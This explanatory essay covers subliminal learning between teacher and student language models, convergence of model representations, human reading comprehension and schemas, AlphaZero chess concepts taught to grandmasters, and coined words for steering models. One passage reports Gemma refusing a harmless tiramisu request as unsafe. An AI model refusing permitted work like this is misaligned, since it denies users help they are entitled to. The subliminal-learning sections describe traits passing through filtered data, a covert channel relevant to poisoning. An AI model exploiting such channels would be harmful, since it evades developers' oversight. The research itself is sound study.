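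A single vector does not explain everything that students learn this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students also learned abilities from unrelated data. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best vector the researchers found raised it only to 48.8%. The trait can also change between teacher and student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's trait, sometimes more strongly than that trait itself.

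A teacher may not be necessary. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers. They calculated how much each number would push a model toward naming elephants as its favorite animal, then removed some of the numbers that pushed the other way. This changed the models' reported favorite. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random starts. The result is preliminary, and the researchers don't know why the method works. But the numbers contained no message for anyone to find, and their effect depends on the weights of the model that trains on them.

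### How robust is the effect?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, which adds a few rank-one updates to each weight matrix. The number of these updates is the adapter's rank. Nief and colleagues found the strongest effects at intermediate ranks, and no effect when they trained all the weights.

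The student's prompt also mattered. Qwen's default instruction begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." When this text was present in both training and testing, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favorite animal, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers left the text out of the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. A student can therefore have a preference in its weights but hardly show it when the prompt lacks the words that activate it.

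The title claims too much, though. Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning while training all the weights of Pythia 160M, a small open model. To test whether teacher and student need the same starting weights, they first had to retrain some models, because published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and by how much those students typically exceeded their matched controls.

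| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest rates are far above chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary. This doesn't contradict the theoretical argument, which is only that they are enough. But the gains are usually much smaller without them, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text.

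Tang and colleagues also question what the shuffling experiment showed. They replaced each number with a random one, matching only how often the teacher started its replies with each number. In three versions of Pythia 160M, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, while in OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%. The preference thus seems to lie mainly in the choice of numbers for some models and in their arrangement for others.

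Preferences passed between different models more easily when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage here. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because a teacher that prefers bears gives words related to bears higher probabilities, even where the text doesn't mention bears. Excluding animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the effect.

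The experiments with numbers are the clearest example so far of information that one reader can use and another cannot. A person who studies the number lists learns nothing about owls, but a student model trained on them comes to prefer owls if its weights match the teacher's. The match doesn't have to be perfect, though a close one helps a great deal. A researcher with the right model can also uncover the preference. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, earlier work recovered a teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. The same paper identifies the trait from the student's adapter, using directions for words computed from the base model.

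Developers who train new models on the outputs of old ones can filter out every mention of a trait and still pass it on, so they need to know which model produced the data as well as what the data contains.

### Do separately trained models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks grow, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The weak transfer between different models might suggest nearly the opposite, that each model has a private code. The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

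*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains how to compare two models by checking which inputs each one represents as similar. Suppose an image model places a picture of a cat closest to pictures of a dog and a fox, while a language model places the word "cat" closest to "dog" and "tiger". The models share one of the two nearest neighbors, so the overlap is 50%. Averaging the overlap over many inputs gives a score for the pair. The measure doesn't compare vectors entry by entry, so it works even if the models have different axes or different numbers of dimensions.

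Huh and colleagues also give a more exact version of the claim, which concerns how often events occur together. If $a$ and $b$ are events, the dot product of their vectors should reproduce

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If cats and whiskers each appear in 1% of scenes, and together in 0.5%, they appear together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the value is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. Two models that learned these frequencies from the same world would have the same dot products, although their vectors could differ by a rotation.

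If different models arrange meanings in the same way, we should be able to translate between them by matching the arrangements. For example, if the vectors for three texts form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 in both models, we can match each text's vector in one model to its vector in the other using only the distances. If all the sides were equal, we couldn't tell which corner was which.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this for real models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's through a shared space, without any examples of the same text encoded by both models. Training favors translations that resemble the other model's own vectors and that return to the original when translated back.

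| Granite to GTR | Average cosine similarity | Correct vector ranked first | Average rank of correct vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Baseline that matches the two sets of vectors | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, but by itself it would be a misleading measure here. In translations from Granite to another model, GTE, the baseline scored 0.85, almost as high as vec2vec's 0.87. Yet the baseline never ranked the correct vector first, while vec2vec did so 95% of the time.

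The result shows that these models arrange texts in similar ways. It doesn't show that they are converging on reality, because they learn from similar kinds of text and could share its biases. The result also concerns the vectors that models produce, not the weights that produce them. Vec2vec has to be trained on many vectors from both models before it can translate any.

Critics of the broader hypothesis doubt both the measurements and the interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models has appeared only with the nearest-neighbor measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the measurements on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that challenge implies that some of the apparent convergence may come from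 chance correlations, which can arise more easily as models grow.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. Correlations can't show whether a neuron like 4e:55 represents "cat or car" or "pointed shape". Two models might match on every similarity score and still represent different things. Theiss and colleagues showed that similarity scores can also differ between networks that compute the same function.

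*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have much in common but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the frequencies of events in the world are not a representation, so a model's representations can't converge to them. This objection seems partly about wording, because the version with dot products does specify what the models' representations should look like. But someone still has to decide what counts as an event in that version.

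Huh and colleagues could be right even if numbers can't carry a love of owls from any model to any other. Blank and colleagues distinguish two effects of adding a vector for a trait. It changes a model's outputs about the trait, perhaps similarly in many models, and it changes unrelated outputs in ways specific to that model. Training on text about animals leads every model to place owls near hawks, but does little to connect owls with 347. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such accidental links come from the starting weights, so teacher and student would need the same starting weights. The weak effects that Tang and colleagues found between different models suggest that training on similar text can also produce a few of the same links.

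## How people build their own understanding: a laundry text and AlphaZero's chess ideas

A student model can pick up its teacher's liking for owls from lists of numbers because the two models' weights nearly match. People have no such match with a model or with each other, so they have to learn from things like words, pictures and examples. How much they learn from these depends on what they already know. Psychologists showed this with a short English text decades before large language models existed.

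Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* quotes the opening of the text: "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." The rest is just as plain, yet few people can tell that it is about washing clothes.

John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played a recording of this passage to three groups of people. One group learned the topic beforehand, another learned it right afterward, and the third never learned it. Everyone then rated how well they had understood the passage and wrote down what they remembered.

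| When people learned the topic | Comprehension (out of 7) | Ideas recalled (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| After the passage | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Before the passage | 4.5 | 5.8 |

Learning the topic beforehand doubled recall, while learning it afterwards did not help. If the topic had merely helped people search their memories, it should have helped the second group too. Presumably everyone knew how to wash clothes, but only the first group could use that knowledge while listening.

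In another of their experiments, the text described a man serenading a woman at a high window through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. People who first saw a picture of the scene recalled 8 of 14 ideas. People who first saw a picture of the same objects arranged differently recalled only 4, hardly more than those who saw no picture. The rearranged picture showed them what objects the text was about, but not how the objects were related.

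Psychology Rocks prints a third passage, in which "a newspaper is better than a magazine", a seashore is better than a street, and birds seldom get too close. It seems like nonsense until the reader learns that it is about flying a kite.

### Schemas and situation models

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had already studied what readers add to a text. His 1932 book described how English people retold a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts". Their versions became shorter and more conventional. People turned canoes into boats and left out details that made little sense to them. Bartlett used the word "schema" for the organized past experience that shapes such memories. A schema for laundry includes sorting, washing and drying, so a reader who has it in mind takes the "groups" to be whites and colors, although the text mentions neither.

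Walter Kintsch, working partly with Teun van Dijk, developed a more detailed account. A reader can retain the exact words of a text, the ideas its sentences state (the textbase), or a model of the situation it describes (the situation model). Someone who doesn't know that the passage is about laundry can still build a textbase, and can answer that the first step is to arrange things into groups. But they couldn't explain why one red sock in the wrong group would be a problem. That requires a situation model, which combines the text with what the reader knows about dye and hot water.

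In a theory from 1988, Kintsch proposed that readers build this model in two stages. Each word first brings up its associations, whether or not they are relevant. Associations that fit together then strengthen one another and suppress the rest. In a much simplified version, suppose the word "pile" supports two interpretations equally, clothes and paperwork, and each interpretation weakens the other by its own strength:

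$$c = \max(0,\, 1 + t - p), \qquad p = \max(0,\, 1 - c)$$

Here $c$ is the strength of "clothes", $p$ is the strength of "paperwork", and $t$ is 1 if the reader knows that the topic is washing and 0 otherwise. If the reader knows the topic, the only solution is $c = 2$ and $p = 0$. Otherwise, any two strengths that add up to 1 are a solution, so the reader can't tell from the word which interpretation is right.

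A reader can also settle on an interpretation that the writer didn't intend. *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* describes experiments in which Black and white eighth graders read about "sounding", a ritual exchange of insults found mainly in Black communities. The Black students tended to read the passage as verbal play, and the white students as physical aggression. People who hear the laundry text without being told its topic notice that they don't understand it. The white students had an interpretation that seemed to work, so they had less reason to suspect they were missing something.

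### Do words contain ideas?

In *The conduit metaphor*, Reddy (1979) argued that English hides how much readers contribute. People talk about putting thoughts into words, getting an idea across, or finding the meaning in a paragraph. These phrases treat words as packages that carry ideas from one head to another. If communication worked like this, the listener would only have to unpack the idea, and any failure would be the speaker's fault for packing it badly.

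Reddy instead imagined people who live in separate, walled-off areas and can exchange drawings but not objects. Someone who lives among trees draws a wooden rake for clearing leaves. A neighbor who lives among rocks follows the drawing with local materials, finds the result unsuitable, and turns it into a tool for digging out stones. Both think they are discussing the same tool, and they exchange many more drawings before they find out otherwise. On this view, understanding takes work, and some misunderstanding is normal.

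Reddy went further and held that books contain no ideas, only the opportunity for readers to reconstruct them. This is too strong if it means that the text contributes little. The words rule out most of the situations a reader might imagine, even if they don't supply the right one. A reader who thought the laundry passage was about baking bread, for example, would soon reach sentences that didn't fit. It is more accurate to say that a text contains usable information for some readers and not for others, as Xu and colleagues would say of an encrypted message.

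The right words may not be enough to give a person a model's knowledge, although the same metaphor implies that they would be. A correct description of an activation may be like the laundry text without its topic. The reader also needs experience of the thing described, and if only a machine has learned it, perhaps nobody has that experience yet.

### Looking for ideas in a chess network

AlphaZero, a chess program DeepMind introduced in 2017, gave researchers a good way to test whether people can learn such things. It can't explain its moves because it isn't a language model. Its neural network learned only from games against itself. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. A search procedure then uses these numbers to explore promising sequences of moves.

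AlphaZero plays chess better than any person and never saw a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations, as they report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million weights. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers are therefore a natural place to look for ideas unknown to people, though this result doesn't prove that they contain any.

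In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lack, and then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activations.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and on positions from grandmasters' games. They then counted the independent directions that each set of activations spans. In layer 19, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, they found 6,771 and 6,544. The 5% and 3% differences suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but a direction is not necessarily a concept,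 and the additional directions could reflect unusual positions rather than better ideas.

The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they looked for positions in which two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The versions differ by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker one.

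For each concept, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with an inferior sequence it had also considered. They looked for a direction $v$ along which the preferred sequence scored at least as high at every step:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse sequence. The quantity to minimize, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, it favors directions with few nonzero entries.

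Suppose a layer has two neurons. The better sequence gives the activations $(3, 1)$ at the first step and $(4, 2)$ at the second, while the worse one gives $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. The differences are $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$. We require the dot product of $v$ with each difference to be at least 1, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy the conditions. The smallest solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$. The second neuron gets zero weight because it is more active for the worse sequence at the first step and for the better sequence at the second.

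Many directions fit a single comparison, so Schut and colleagues added inferior sequences that branch off at later moves. They also reversed the inequality to look for plans that prevent something from happening. No one had to name the concept or know in advance what it would be.

### Useful and new

Most directions found this way are not worth teaching. Some represent ideas that people already have, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected positions in which the concept's direction separated the preferred moves from the inferior ones. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in these positions. They trained the student to match the finished AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions,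 which is a form of distillation, and tested it on others.

For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's positions improved faster on new examples of that concept. They also improved more on random positions, so the gain can't be due to the concept alone. The selected positions may have been better exercises in general. The student was also an earlier version of its teacher. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this makes learning unusually easy, so a concept that passes this test might still be hard for a person to learn.

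This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then checked whether the rest were new to people. They took the main directions in the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games, and calculated how well each set could reproduce the concept's direction. With $k$ directions $u_i$ from each set, the novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AlphaZero}} \Big\rVert^2$$

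Suppose the concept is $(0, 1)$ and each set of games has one direction, $(1, 0)$ for human games and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for AlphaZero's. No multiple of the human direction is closer to the concept than $(0, 0)$, so the human error is 1. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction is $(0.48, 0.64)$, with an error of 0.36, so the score is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

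The score measures what appears in human games, which can differ from what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely play it, because it is too risky against a human opponent and they would have to calculate its consequences in limited time.

### Four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former holders of a world championship title. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the results are anonymous. Each studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. The experiment had three phases:

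1. The grandmaster chose a move in four positions for each concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same positions again with the moves AlphaZero would play and how it expected the game to continue.
3. The grandmaster chose a move in new positions for the same concepts.

The researchers never told the players what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

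| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though one accounted for nearly half of the total gain. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time.

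Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could affect the average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles. The improvement is still encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error suggests. They call the study a proof of concept.

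The article describes no control group, such as players who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles could have been easier by chance, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. They also acknowledge that the solutions may have encouraged the players to look for complicated, unnatural moves in general, but they think this is less likely with top grandmasters, who look for such moves anyway. A better comparison would be to teach a player one concept and test them on another, much as the researchers trained some of the student networks on random positions. If the player improved just as much on the second concept, they would have learned AlphaZero's style rather than a particular concept.

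### Did they learn the same idea?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the center. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black to advance a pawn, and then retreats it to the same square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, though the detour looks pointless. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

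In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive goals, often by placing one's own pieces better. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The player who studied this concept improved from a score of 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

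The researchers also calculated how the concept relates to ones that already have names, and found positive links to "space" (the amount of the board a player controls) and "recapture". These links give a person something familiar to start from, but many different ideas could share them.

A grandmaster could have solved more puzzles by learning AlphaZero's concept or by learning a simpler rule, such as "consider a quiet move before attacking". We can't tell which from their correct answers. Labeling a neuron that responds to both cats and cars poses the same problem, except that here the label has to describe what is in the grandmaster's head as well as what is in the network.

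The test could be more informative if it included similar-looking positions in which AlphaZero prefers the natural move. Someone who had only learned to distrust natural moves would get these wrong, while a player who had learned the concept should be able to tell when it applies. Even then, success would show only that the player and AlphaZero agree on when to use an idea. They might still represent it differently.

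The study is still better evidence of transfer than a plausible description would be, because the players had to use what they had learned in positions they had not seen. The researchers chose top players because they expected the new ideas to lie just beyond what people with such unusually good preparation could find alone. The idea comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called what a learner can do only with help the zone of proximal development. A beginner shown the same bishop move would probably think it wasted a turn.

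### New words for machines' ideas

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid describing the concepts. In many other fields, people can't test an idea as quickly as in chess, so they need to discuss it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that discussing such concepts will require new words. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study.

They think that a familiar word encourages people to assume too much. If researchers call something a "sentiment neuron", people can easily forget that it may detect something different from what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them to check what the neuron detects. The word should also be neither too specific nor too general to be useful, and people could combine it with ordinary words.

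Hewitt and colleagues tested a simple way to create such words. They added a new token $w$ to a language model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding $E_w$, leaving every other weight unchanged:

$$\min_{E_w} \; \text{average of } \mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)$$

The prompt $x$ contains the new word, $y_c$ is a response the word should produce, and $y_r$ is one it should not. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as $y_c$ becomes more likely relative to $y_r$. Training would adjust 768 numbers in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The model behaves exactly as before on prompts that don't contain the word.

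In their first experiment, they trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests for a response of a certain length. Google's Gemma model never met requests for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words when they used "ensure", but often did when they used the new word.

They also trained a new word to make answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7. Even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number, whereas ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more, and its chance of success rose sharply.

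These two words convey human ideas to a model. To get an idea from the model instead, the researchers had Gemma rate several of its own responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then trained a word to make the highly rated ones more likely. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this new sense, the answer was effusive. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused to provide an unsafe recipe, and refusals were often the responses it had rated lowest. The word therefore worked correctly with "not", although training had never combined the two. But its effect on the ratings was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2.

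In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers asked models to explain their new words. One word had made a model give wrong answers, and the model correctly described this effect. They also put such descriptions into prompts in place of the word to see whether they had the same effect. This is a better check than judging descriptions by whether they sound right, which is also a problem with verbalizers. New words worked better than examples in the prompt for controlling several properties of a response at once.

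Some of the explanations made no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. The model offered "lack" as a synonym, and its responses became much shorter when the researchers asked for "a lack answer". A person can use this word to control the model without understanding why it works.

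Hewitt and colleagues discuss four objections to their proposal, including that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. They reply that the concepts of models with superhuman abilities will probably move further from ours, since we can't already have the ideas behind things we don't know how to do. AlphaZero is evidence for this, though only for a narrow skill.

Another objection is that existing words are enough because we can always write a longer description. "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" concedes that this may be possible, but points out how awkward it would be to discuss houses without the word "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the title's claim that we can't understand AI without them.

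The other two objections come from researchers who would rather fully map a network's mechanisms. Hewitt and colleagues answer that such a map would be too large to use, and that biologists still can't explain a small worm's behavior from the complete wiring of its nervous system. People probably do need some simplification, but researchers also need to check a new word against the mechanism, or it may lump together things that the network treats differently.

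The laundry experiment suggests a more basic limit. The title "washing clothes" works because readers already know how to wash clothes. A made-up word as the title would have helped nobody. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. People would have to learn the word from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's puzzles. The word would then help them remember the idea and discuss it. Models need help with new words too. The paper that recounts the "lack" result cites earlier work in which replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym cut machine translation performance almost in half.

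### Everything a Go program knows

A participant in an online forum on AI safety challenged people to learn all the knowledge about Go stored in the best Go program. The challenger would have been surprised if this took less than ten years of one person's work. A critic doubted that it was possible, and compared it to turning an athlete's instincts into a list of statements. The challenger replied that the statements could take the form "in this kind of situation, it's a good idea to do this". The critic thought this sounded like a return to the handwritten rules of early AI.

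In one sense, such a list must exist, because it could state the program's move for every position. But Go has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, so nobody could write the list down. The weight file is far shorter, and together with the search procedure it determines every move, but reading the file wouldn't teach anyone to play Go. The challenge is only interesting if the statements must be few enough to learn and must use terms a player can apply.

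The difficulty is mostly in describing when a rule applies. "Provoke the pawn before retreating the bishop" is clear, but it is good advice in some chess positions and a waste of time in others that look much the same. AlphaZero tells them apart using thousands of activations and a search. A new word for the right kind of position would shorten the rule, but only for players who had seen enough examples to recognize such positions, so much of the knowledge would be in the trained player rather than in the rule.

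Participants in the forum discussion also asked when a program knows something. A program that trains for a million years before its first move knows nothing about good play at the start and a great deal by the end. The challenger responded by asking what the program knows at each point. AlphaZero presents a milder version of this problem because its search can find things during a game that the network alone would miss. Even a player who had learned every concept in the weights might have to calculate several moves ahead to see that the queen sacrifice works.

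Some networks can be turned into statements completely. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote Astra's Breakout network as a short Python program that made the same moves, but Astra had built that network from a rule. Much of what a Go network learns from millions of games may have no shorter form that people could use, though nobody has shown this. The grandmasters' results suggest that at least some of it can be taught without being stated. One way to measure progress on the challenge is to ask a person to predict the program's moves in new positions without running it. In Schut and colleagues' version of this test, four of the world's best chess players still disagreed with AlphaZero on 27 of the 51 final puzzles.
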